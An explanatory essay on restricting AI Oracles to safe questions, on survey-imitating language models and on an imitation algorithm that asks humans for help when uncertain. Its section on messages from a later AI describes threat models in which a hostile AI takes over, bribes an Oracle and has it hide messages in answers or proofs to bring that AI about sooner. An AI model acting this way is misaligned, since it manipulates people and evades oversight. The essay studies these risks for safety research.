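William_S's entry for the low-bandwidth Oracle starts from a plan for building a safe AI. People list, say, 50 lines of thought about what might be wrong with the plan, and the Oracle picks one. As with the research projects in Armstrong's example, they also pick one at random, spend a fixed time thinking about both, and reward the Oracle if they judge its pick more useful.

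Only the Oracle's choice of item varies, and it carries less than 6 bits. No episode goes unread, but the experts spend half their time in each one on the random item. It also helps if the judges don't know which item the Oracle chose, as in Dai's entry for finding overlooked forum comments, which mixes the Oracle's pick with random ones.

An Oracle can make experts much more likely to find a fatal flaw. If only one of the 50 lines would expose the flaw, experts who examine two at random find it 4% of the time. With an Oracle that identifies the right line 60% of the time, they find it about 61% of the time.

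The reward doesn't quite match this goal, though. Suppose one line of thought is certain to turn up a minor mistake, another has a 30% chance of exposing a fatal flaw and otherwise yields nothing, and the rest yield nothing. Compared with a random pick that yields nothing, the first always wins, while the second wins 65% of the time if the judges break ties with a coin flip. The Oracle therefore recommends the first. A reward that grows with the margin of usefulness would correct this, but judges would still be scoring how useful a criticism looked to them. When an entrant with a similar idea raised that problem, Armstrong replied that it will remain until someone can measure actual insight.

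In the winning low-bandwidth entry, Dai proposes asking the Oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. The allowed answers are coordinates on Earth combined with a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. At ten-metre accuracy, there are about 1.5 trillion possible coordinates on land, so choosing one conveys about 40 bits, as much as eight or nine random letters. People can't check that many answers one by one, so safety depends on coordinates being hard to use for persuasion.

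Researchers have since tried nearly the smallest possible version of such a question, a choice between two ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to pick which of two research ideas did better on public leaderboards matched or beat leading general models at that task. The experiments do not show how much such a model would help researchers draw up a shortlist.

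### Work that people would have done anyway

Armstrong noticed that the best counterfactual entries had the Oracle automate or speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have achieved if they had done it. This is largely because of the scoring. For most questions worth asking, somebody has to do the work in the unread episodes to produce an answer to score the Oracle against.

If no human would solve a problem in the next three months, an accurate forecast of the posts from that period won't contain the solution, however capable the Oracle is. Hubinger's entry tries to raise this limit by providing helpers for the human. Other entrants avoided it by choosing tasks a machine can score without any human answer, such as proving a theorem or writing a program that beats a given opponent at a game. Armstrong objected that a correct proof can still carry a hidden message in unnecessary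 steps. Some commenters suggested demanding the shortest proof, but the Oracle would then also have to prove that no shorter one exists. If people only need to know that the theorem is true, a proof checker can output one bit showing whether the proof is valid, then delete the proof.

One of Dai's entries asks the Oracle to predict next year's newspapers, partly to get warnings of disasters. Dai noticed that if a disaster destroyed the Oracle or its scoring equipment, the Oracle couldn't be rewarded for predicting it. Training therefore gives the Oracle no incentive to predict the worst disasters, and a reassuring newspaper could give readers a false sense of security.

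Even answers limited to human level can be very valuable if they come early. A criticism of a plan, for example, is far more useful before the launch than a year after it. One entrant wanted to know what he would think about a problem after working on it for ten years. Someone who could get the human research of ten years from now within a few months would have little need for a superhuman answer. A single unread episode of that question would last ten years, but in principle forty three-month forecasts could cover the same period, with people reading each one before asking for the next. If 1% of episodes are unread, there is a 67% chance that people can read all forty answers.

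Forecasts lose accuracy as they build on one another. If each forecast kept 90% of the substance of the real work, and every later one built on it, 1.5% would be left after forty rounds. An unread episode also checks only the step it falls on, so nobody would have tested the whole chain. Saving three months seems realistic, but saving ten years this way requires forecasts far better than any that researchers have measured.

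### Messages from a later AI

A commenter asked Dai what would happen if another AI would have written some of the predicted posts to manipulate people. The Oracle would pass these on even without a bad motive, because a faithful prediction would include them. Dai suggested having the Oracle predict posts on a more secure forum instead, such as a research team's internal one.

The flaw that won cousin_it 150 dollars is more general. In cousin_it's own entry, the Oracle predicts a message that people promise to write if its answer goes unread. They will spend a week watching events, then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. Suppose a hostile AI would seize control on 30 June. If people ask the Oracle on 25 June what they would write a week later, the AI will be in charge by then and can write the message itself. It could persuade readers to build it at once, so that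 it exists by 26 June. An Oracle consulted on 20 June about a message from 27 June would then predict text from this earlier AI. As long as the periods overlap, the AI can influence still earlier answers in the same way.

The AI gains nothing in the world where it writes the message, because nobody read the Oracle's answer in that world. It would be making a sacrifice to benefit itself in a world where the random draw came out differently. Dai pointed out that the attack depends on the AI accepting such bargains, and decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should.

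Armstrong describes a version of the problem that arises even if the forecast is only a number. A hostile AI that takes over before the scoring can make the forecast come true or give the Oracle the highest possible reward. In return, the Oracle has to put a message in its answer, perhaps in the last few digits, that brings the AI into existence sooner. Careful scoring doesn't remove this incentive, because the AI controls the quantity being predicted.

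cousin_it first proposed using only short-range Oracles and never consulting one during a period that another is predicting. All users worldwide would have to comply, and many would be tempted not to. Under a less burdensome rule that came out of the discussion, people stop using Oracles for $N$ days whenever an answer that looks $N$ days ahead goes unread. The world that each Oracle predicts then contains no answers from later Oracles that could continue the chain. As long as answers get read, people can consult Oracles as often as they like, and they can insure themselves against the rare pauses. If people ask one question a day and 1% of answers go unread, they pause about 6% of the time with a seven-day range and almost half the time with the 90-day range in the forum example.

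The rule stops the chain, but a hostile AI that arises within the $N$ days for other reasons can still write to the people who asked. Armstrong thought the problem was hard and found no clean solution. He suggested prediction ranges of a few minutes, which would leave an AI almost no time to take over and deliver its bribe, and he was willing to allow longer answers when the range is short. People could also agree on a date that no prediction may cross, or shut the Oracles down without reward when a takeover looks imminent. He took some comfort in thinking that the chain can only hasten a hostile AI that was coming anyway, though he conceded that Oracles able to bargain with one another might bring one about.

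Gurkenglas, who won 25 dollars for a different entry, proposed never reading a predicted message at all. The Oracle would supply 100 possible messages, and software would answer a question about the whole collection, with enough random noise that changing any one message alters the probability of each answer by at most 1%. If hostile AIs wrote ten of the messages, they could raise the probability of an answer by a factor of at most

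$$1.01^{10} \approx 1.10$$

This limits their influence well, but Dai objected that it rules out all of his own entries, because nobody can read a research post from a noisy statistic.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* extends the worry to users who ask for something better than people are likely to write. Let $h$ be the probability that humans produce a given piece of research by a certain date, and $q$ the probability that a hostile AI already exists and would supply it. Given that the research appears, the probability that the AI wrote it is

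$$\frac{q}{q+h}$$

Suppose $q$ is one in 10,000. If users ask for a result that people have a one in 1,000 chance ($h$) of reaching within a year, the AI is the author about 9% of the time. If they ask for it within a month, and $h$ falls to one in 100,000, the figure rises to 91%. Shortening the range normally helps, but not when users also demand an unlikely result.

Dai's entry avoids this problem because it asks for the best posts whatever their quality, but a hostile AI could still appear during the three months. Hubinger and his co-authors conclude that, unless this risk can be avoided, predicting future research is safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway. One of their remedies is to ask for less, and to stop making requests more ambitious once the answers no longer improve. Armstrong's pattern therefore implies a ceiling that is partly a safety limit.

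### Asking a language model for the post

In July 2020, a month after the results, participants in another forum discussion considered what would go wrong if a future language model, as good as a team of experts, wrote posts for the Alignment Forum. One participant gave the suggested opening lines to an existing model and posted the first result. The text fluently set out a plan to compare methods of inspecting AI systems, then digressed into definitions of "artificial intelligence".

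Some of the imagined dangers were half joking, such as a post describing a card game so enjoyable that researchers stop working. One serious danger was that a model writing about a hostile AI might begin to imitate one halfway through. Even without hostility, researchers who choose their next projects from generated text could drift in a direction nobody intended, because training rewards likely text, which is not quite the same as good argument.

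In later models, the answer depended heavily on whom the model seemed to be predicting. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a version of GPT-3.5 given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" wrote that there is no single solution. When the title also attributed the text to a well-known alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. This is evidence about what such a report would claim, but little evidence about whether the model had a solution. Another GPT-3.5 model wrote an article about AI and, when asked to complete the author line, put "an AI writer". The models also seemed to treat articles with future dates as fiction, so someone who asked for a post from 2030 would probably have got a present-day author's idea of one.

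Models now propose research ideas and carry them out, so people can ask for the work directly instead of asking what humans would have written. Forecasting human research has meanwhile become something researchers can measure. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, gave models the main references of real AI papers and asked for each paper's title and abstract. A judge model scored the results from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real ones:

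| Text compared with the real abstract | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same field | 1.3 |
| One of the paper's own main references | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o's prediction | 4.7 |
| GPT-5's prediction | 5.6 |
| Prediction by a GPT-5 agent that could search earlier papers | 5.9 |
| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10 |

The best system gained only about a point and a half over submitting one of the references. It was also given the paper's reference list, which Dai's Oracle would not get, and such a list reveals much of what a paper is about. Some individual predictions were very close. For a paper on detecting unanswerable questions from directions in a model's internal activity, the agent proposed nearly the same method and scored 9. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

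Ajith and colleagues also tried the chain of forecasts by having models generate a whole year of papers. The synthetic papers were less varied and less novel than the ones people wrote in the same period. Researchers who chose their next projects from the synthetic papers would narrow their field, much as the participant in 2020 had feared.

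## Asking a fixed questionnaire: models that imitate survey respondents

Entrants in Armstrong's contest were looking for new questions, whereas survey researchers usually write one questionnaire and put it to thousands of people. Several groups have built models that answer such questionnaires, or take part in psychology experiments, as particular people would. They built them to save time and money in social science, not as a safety protocol, and most users change the questions whenever they like. But researchers have compared the models' answers with real people's on many questions, both familiar and new, so the models are a good working example of what a fixed question list achieves.

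The main advantage of a fixed questionnaire is that designers can put every question to real people and compare their answers with the model's before anyone relies on it. They can then remove any question the model does badly on. They can't do this for questions that users make up later.

### What 1,000 people can check

Suppose the list has 100 yes-or-no questions, and 1,000 people drawn at random from the population answer all of them. For one question, let $p$ be the share of the population that would say yes and $\hat p$ the share of the sample that does. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the chance that the two are far apart. For $n$ people and any margin $t$,

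$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

With 1,000 people, a single question has at most a 5% chance of being off by more than 4.3 percentage points. But with 100 questions there are 100 chances for something to go wrong. The union bound deals with this by adding up the separate chances, so the probability that at least one of $k$ questions is off by $t$ or more is at most $2k\,e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to the risk we accept, $\delta$, and solving for $t$ gives

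$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 100 / 0.05)}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.064$$

So with 95% confidence, all 100 measured rates are within about 6.4 points of the true ones. The questions can be closely related, because the union bound doesn't require them to be independent. A longer list widens the margin only slightly, since $k$ appears only inside a logarithm. With 10,000 questions, the margin would be 8 points.

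The same calculation can test how well a model imitates respondents. The developers simulate each of the 1,000 people and record, for each question, whether the simulation gives the same answer as the person. A match is also a yes-or-no outcome, so the measured match rates are within 6.4 points of the true ones too, provided that the developers have frozen the model and did not train it on these people's answers. If the simulations match 80% of the people on some question, they would match at least 73.6% of the population. The designers can then remove every question with a low match rate without weakening the guarantee for the rest, because the bound covers all 100 questions at once.

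A fixed list also makes it possible to check combinations of answers. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that simulated questionnaires can look accurate on each question but still mislead anyone who uses several answers together, for instance to sort customers into groups. A hundred questions form 4,950 pairs, and answers from the same 1,000 people are enough to check how often both answers in each pair are yes, with a margin of 7.8 points.

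All this applies only to the population the sample came from, at the time of the survey. It also requires a random sample, but most studies of survey imitators use paid volunteers selected to match national quotas.

### When the answers suggest the next question

The guarantee fails if someone writes new questions after seeing the results and checks them on the same people. Suppose half of the 1,000 people support a new tax, and all 1,000 also answer 100 yes-or-no questions that are unrelated to the tax and to one another. Each question splits the population evenly. By chance, the answers to each question will match support for the tax slightly more or less than half the time, typically by a little over one percentage point.

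An analyst notes which answer the supporters happened to favour on each question, then adds a 101st question, which asks whether the person gave the supporters' answer to most of the 100. The new question distinguishes supporters from opponents correctly about 60% of the time in this sample, but only 50% of the time in the population, which is no better than chance. This 10-point error exceeds the 6.4-point margin that the formula gives for 101 questions fixed in advance.

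The formula covers only the questions on the list. The analyst's question was one of $2^{100}$ possible combinations, and the analyst used the data to pick the one that best fitted chance patterns in the sample. A margin that covered every combination would be 19 points. Developers of models that imitate survey respondents run the same risk when they reword a prompt after each test and test again on the same people. The match rate rises partly because the new prompt suits those 1,000 people.

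Statisticians call such questions adaptive. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) notes that the theory of statistical validity usually assumes that analysts specify all their questions before they collect the data, but in practice they often choose questions after seeing earlier results. The simplest remedy is to find new people for every question. Keeping the 6.4-point margin for 100 adaptive questions then takes 100 groups of 1,000, or 100,000 people.

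Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe a remedy based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to each published result so that no single person's data affects it much. The analyst then learns about the population but very little about the quirks of the particular sample, and so cannot tailor the next question to them. The number of people needed no longer grows in proportion to the number of questions, but only with a power of its logarithm, which is nearly as good as for questions fixed in advance. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, answering more than roughly $n^2$ adaptive questions from $n$ people takes an impractical amount of computing.

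A fixed list is therefore the simplest way to keep the check valid, though not the only one. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) points out that when questions are fixed in advance, the plain average of the sample's answers is good enough, and its error grows only with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, where $k$ is the number of questions and $n$ is the sample size. Nobody has to add noise or track what earlier results have revealed.

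### A thousand interviews

A digital twin is a language model given one real person's answers or life story and told to respond as that person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Repeating everything except the interview two weeks later showed how consistent each participant's responses were.

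The study became famous for finding that the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. This is less impressive than it sounds, because on the study's current figures, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with newer models and directly tested how much it helps to have the question on the list. They gave an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, each person's interview and answers to other questions. In one version, they also trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions it would be asked.

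| Method | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, given interview and other survey answers | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees, trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, given interview and other survey answers, and trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
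| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Training on the questions raised Qwen's accuracy by 6.2 points, closing more than half the gap between the untrained version and people's own consistency. The decision trees, an older statistical method that uses no language model, did as well as Claude Opus 5.5. So once people have answered a question, ordinary statistics can provide much of what a very capable model contributes.

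The economic games, in which the twins predicted how much money a person would share or risk, were harder. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Training on the games reduced the error to 0.24, but the model did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A fixed list of questions would have revealed the problem before anyone used the twins to predict what people do with money.

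The researchers also say that a costly interview is worthwhile only if it covers the subject of the later questions, and that an interview about fashion would help little with questions about exercise. Three of them co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

### The same people, new studies

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins of survey respondents. Over four rounds, 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and reactions to classic experiments. The researchers left 88 of the questions out of the data used to build the twins and asked people those questions again in the last round. The twins' accuracy on them was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people's own repeated answers and 59.2% for random guessing. Guessing scores this high because a near miss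 on a scale earns partial credit.

Some of the twins' errors came from not reproducing people's biases. In one experiment, people estimate how many African countries are in the United Nations after seeing a high or low number, which usually pulls their estimates towards it. Almost 99% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, so the number had no effect. In another, about 45% of people said they would refuse a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing them but protected them from a flu that had a 10% chance of killing them. Only 4% of the twins refused.

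These were well-known experiments that the models had probably read about. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, privacy, luxury goods and political donations. They compared twins that had all of a person's earlier answers with simpler versions:

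| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

On the new studies, the twins beat random guessing by about 12 points, almost the same as on the classic experiments. But a model given no information about the person achieved most of that gain, and adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts barely increased it. The personal answers helped somewhat to predict who would score higher than whom, but the correlation of 0.20 is still weak. The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

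One comparison does suggest that the twins' answers depend on whether the models have seen an experiment before. People tend to keep an option that is already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the models had learned the classic result from their training text. If so, a test that used only published experiments would overstate how well a twin predicts anything else.

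Evidence on average effects suggests the opposite. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments covering 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, whose results it could not have memorised. However, it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A researcher could use such a model to choose which of ten messages to test, but should not rely on it to predict how many people the chosen message will persuade.

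### Centaur and its altered experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model that imitates people in psychology experiments. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on written records of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. It receives the instructions and everything that has happened so far in a person's session, then predicts their next choice.

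The researchers withheld a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested on experiments that they had changed or left out of training. The percentages below, converted from the reported log scores, are the typical probability each model gave to the person's actual choice. Rows can't be compared with one another because some tasks have more options.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised psychological model |
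|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar kind of task, with three options in place of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 19% | 15% | none |

Training helped in every row, and it helped about as much on the altered tasks as on the familiar ones. Taken alone, this is evidence that a well-trained imitator can go somewhat beyond its list.

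A larger test of unfamiliar experiments was less favourable. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data and tested them on 18 further experiments from Psych-201, a newer collection covering 208,021 people and described in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). All 14 models beat the best model without this training on familiar experiments, but only three did on the unfamiliar ones. So for most of the models, training on 160 experiments did not make up for starting with a weaker general model. Larger models did better on new experiments, and since the largest of the 14 had 14 billion parameters, Centaur itself, with 70 billion, might do better than any of them.

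Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than producing a whole session, in which the model's own earlier choices become its context. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test by itself. In this test, which was not in Centaur's training data, a player has to work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur was less accurate than people and much more likely to keep following an old rule or abandon a correct one. A specialised model also predicted people's choices on the test better than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues had found human-like play when they ran Centaur alone on three tasks from its training data, though Namazova and colleagues dispute this for one of them.

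### What if the instructions are wrong?

Centaur's accuracy on altered tasks would be less reassuring if its predictions didn't depend on the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could beat specialised models even without a description of the task, because people's earlier choices help to predict their later ones. Someone who has pressed the left button five times in a row may well press it again, whatever the experiment is about.

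In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an instruction to choose the letter J every time. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people's choices very badly. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so when given only the sequence of past choices. But it did best with the original text, so the instructions had some effect.

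The order to choose J is a slightly unfair test, since the rest of the text showed a person who wasn't obeying it. An accurate imitator should predict what that person will do and disregard the order. The result is more worrying for a user who changes the instructions to ask a new question, because the new wording may make little difference to the answer if the model relies mainly on the record of choices.

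Oh and Gobet repeated the test on 27 experiments with eight of their models. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what people saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing. Past choices alone were therefore not enough on most tasks, though the earlier critiques had tested only four tasks each. But the finding that instructions matter little held up. This is harmless for a fixed list, where each experiment always comes with the same instructions, but it gives less reason to expect that a careful description of a new question will get a faithful answer.

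### Old questions and current opinions

Pollsters have run the most practical tests. For Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to build twins of people on Pew's national panel, then gave the twins three recent surveys at roughly the same time as the people. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports between about 3,400 and 6,700 twins per survey. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the people's by an average of 12 percentage points, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. By comparison, a random sample of 1,000 people would, with 95% confidence, give results within 6.9 points of the whole population's on all of 300 yes-or-no questions.

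Many of the largest errors concerned current events. Only 3% of the twins answered that they had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of people. When asked whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade, 98% of the twins chose China, compared with 42% of people, according to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026). Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) found that the twins also chose "not sure" less often than people when it was available, 4% of the time compared with 16%.

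In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested their system on questions that pollsters ask constantly and on less common ones. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. They work with a polling company that would lose business to digital twins, but Pew's results are similar.

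The two studies disagree about presidential approval, though. Pew's twins put it at 46% when the real figure was 34%, despite years of published polls. The answer to a familiar question can change, so designers have to recheck their lists as events move on, at least for questions about the news.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared old and new questions within a single survey, predicting the answers before it took place. For each of the three models tested, the simulated answers differed detectably from the real ones on at least 20 of the 22 main questions. All three models passed on six questions repeated from the previous year's survey. This is only limited support for a fixed list, because one of the models had no special training on earlier surveys, and the six questions, all about difficulties with transport, may simply have been easier to predict.

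*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between a specialised model and general ones. Imam trained a model on more than 12 million published results showing how groups such as women under 30 answered surveys in about 40 European countries. The error is the share of a group's predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result. On opinion surveys from series in the training data, the model's error was 6.1%, level with two versions of Claude. On a separate set of new questions, which were easier for every model, it did worse than both Claude models, with an error of 4.7% compared with their 3.3% and 3.7%.

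Questions can be new to a model in different degrees. On questions with new wording that came almost entirely from familiar survey series, Imam's model was still 4.5% to 5.1% better than a statistical model that used only each group's usual difference from the national result. Its problems began with unfamiliar kinds of survey. Similarly, Centaur handled the magic-carpet story, but smaller related models mostly did badly on unfamiliar experiments. Nobody yet knows how unfamiliar a question can be before these models become unreliable, so a fixed list is a strict way to stay within the range where they work.

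### What is left for the model to do

If 1,000 people have already answered a question, anyone who wants the overall result can look it up. A model is useful only for new respondents, for new conditions, or when another survey would take too long.

These models are most useful for predicting the answers of new respondents. The Qwen model trained on other people's answers matched 75.2% of the answers given by people outside its training data. But collecting the training data and checking the model both require a survey. Toubia and colleagues paid $37 to each person who completed all four rounds, or about $76,000 in total, so a model saves money only if people use it often enough afterwards. A small survey is a good alternative for estimating an average. Peng and colleagues calculate that their twins' average answer was about as far from the truth as the average of ten real people would be.

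Speed matters most when opinions change, which is also when an earlier check is least reliable. When opinions are stable, a simpler method can work without a language model. Imam's model had an error of 4.6% on later rounds of surveys that mostly repeated old questions. Adding the group's last published difference from the national figure to the new national result gave an error of 4.1%. Even a new question may be similar enough to an old one for a simple method to work. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found that language models did not always fill in missing answers better than software that only measured how similar the questions were in meaning.

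A model would be most useful for predicting behaviour under new conditions, because no survey can cover what hasn't happened yet, but the guarantee from the fixed list does not cover those conditions. Imam applied his model to a planned metro closure. A standard formula from transport planning predicted that 9.3% of affected riders would change their behaviour. When the model started from that estimate and adjusted it, it predicted 11.8%. When it had to answer without the formula, it predicted 45%. The closure has not taken place, so nobody knows which figure is closest, but without the formula the model is not a good guide to the effects of a delay, because its answers barely depended on how long the delay would be.

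The same difficulty affects an imitator that works with individual cases. Suppose a model of a hospital doctor is only ever asked whether to admit a patient, and it agreed with the doctor on 95% of 1,000 patients. Because the patients vary even though the question is fixed, this average, like a good training score, gives no assurance that the model will agree with the doctor about an unusual patient or a new disease.

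Imam tried a partial remedy he calls an evidence gate. The system starts from a published figure and uses the model's adjustment only if a simple signal, computed from the model's own output, has coincided with real improvements on that survey. On opinion surveys, an earlier version of the model made adjustments in 74% of cases and kept its full advantage. On a transport company's survey, where the adjustments raised the error from 5.1% to 6.2%, the gate blocked nearly all of them. Setting the gate required real people's answers to half of the questions in each survey. Imam sells the system and has not released the model or named its data sources.

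## An imitator that asks for help when unsure: Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's algorithm

A fixed question list restricts an imitator to familiar questions by forbidding all others. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that accepts any question but asks for help with unfamiliar ones by passing them to the person it imitates. Whether it asks depends on how uncertain it is, and after asking, it waits for the human to choose. Christiano's loop also consults a real human, but it uses a coin flip to decide when and acts without waiting.

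A request for help is worthwhile only when the imitator doesn't yet know the person's habits, and it can know them without being able to predict every choice. A doctor with two equally good drugs to choose from may pick either, and a model that gives each a probability of 50% may already capture her habits perfectly. Asking her again would then waste her time. To detect when the imitator doesn't yet know a person's habits, Cohen and colleagues keep many models of that person and look for questions on which the models disagree.

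### Taking the lowest probability

The algorithm has four steps:

1. The designers start with a set of candidate models of the human and give each a prior weight. After every request, the algorithm multiplies each weight by the probability that model had given to the human's actual choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Only the human's own choices count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It retains a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose $\alpha$, a small number.
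3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any retained model gives.
4. The imitator acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of a request for help.

Write $h$ for everything that has happened so far and $\Pi_h^\alpha$ for the retained models. The imitator takes action $a$ by itself with probability $\pi^i(a \mid h)$ and asks with probability $\theta(h)$, where

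$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi_h^\alpha} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a \pi^i(a \mid h)$$

Suppose a doctor can choose rest or antibiotics, and the algorithm retains two models of her. One gives rest a probability of 0.7 and antibiotics 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator chooses rest with probability 0.5 and antibiotics with probability 0.3, and asks the doctor with probability 0.2. If both models had given each option 0.5, the imitator would never ask, even though her choice would be as unpredictable as a coin flip.

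If the first model is the true one, its weight will gradually grow relative to the other's. With equal starting weights and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the other model drops out and the requests stop after about 56 answers from the doctor, spread over about 280 decisions. With an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$, this takes about 390 answers over 2,000 decisions. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator more cautious, but the doctor has to answer more requests.

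The retained models disagree more on unfamiliar questions. If one gives probability 1 to the doctor raising interest rates and another gives probability 1 to her cutting them, every minimum is zero and the algorithm always sends her the question.

The trader example shows the algorithm's advantage over a coin flip. Suppose the algorithm retains both the model that plans five years ahead and the one that plans fifty, and they differ on one decision in a million. On that decision, the first model accepts the deal with 50% probability and the second with 99%. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 50% for accepting and 1% for declining. These add up to 51%, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 49% of the time. A human therefore sees an informative case about once in two million decisions, compared with once in 100 billion under Christiano's coin flip.

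### The guarantees

Suppose one of the candidates describes the human exactly, and let $w$ be its prior weight. The algorithm can drop this model only if its weight falls below $\alpha$, which takes a run of answers that the other models happen to predict better than the truth does. On average, the inverse of the true model's weight does not rise as answers come in, so the chance that it ever climbs from $1/w$ to $1/\alpha$ is small:

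$$P(\text{the true model is always retained}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

As long as the true model is among those retained, the lowest probability that any retained model gives an action can't be higher than the true one. So the imitator is no more likely to take a given action on its own than the human would be, and it never takes one that the human never would.

An imitator that always asked would satisfy this too, so the theory also has to show that requests become rare. Let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of possible actions and $\theta_t$ the probability of a request at step $t$. Cohen and colleagues prove that

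$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad \text{where } s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The infinite sum of cubes can stay finite only if $\theta_t$, the probability of a request at step $t$, shrinks towards zero, but requests need not stop. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the bound could hold, and the human would still get about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and more after that. If the true model is always retained, nearly the same bound applies to the gap between the imitator's probabilities and the human's, with $s/(1 - \alpha/w)$ in place of $s$.

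The remaining theorems compare whole histories: what happens over $t$ steps with the imitator in place, and what would have happened if the human had chosen every action. The KL divergence between the two is at most

$$\frac{s^{1/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}\, t^{2/3} - \log\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}\right)$$

which grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence per step goes to zero.

The main result concerns bad events. Let $p$ be the probability that some event happens within $t$ steps if the human acts throughout. With the imitator in place, the probability that it happens while the true model is always retained is at most

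$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log \dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

This goes to zero as $p$ does. The proof starts from the fact that an action's total probability, including the human's answers to requests, is at most $1 + \theta$ times the human's own. In the example with two models, if the first is true, the imitator chooses antibiotics itself with probability 0.3 and the doctor's answers add 0.2 × 0.3, for a total of 0.36, or 1.2 times the doctor's 0.3. These factors multiply over a history, but they shrink toward 1 as requests become rare.

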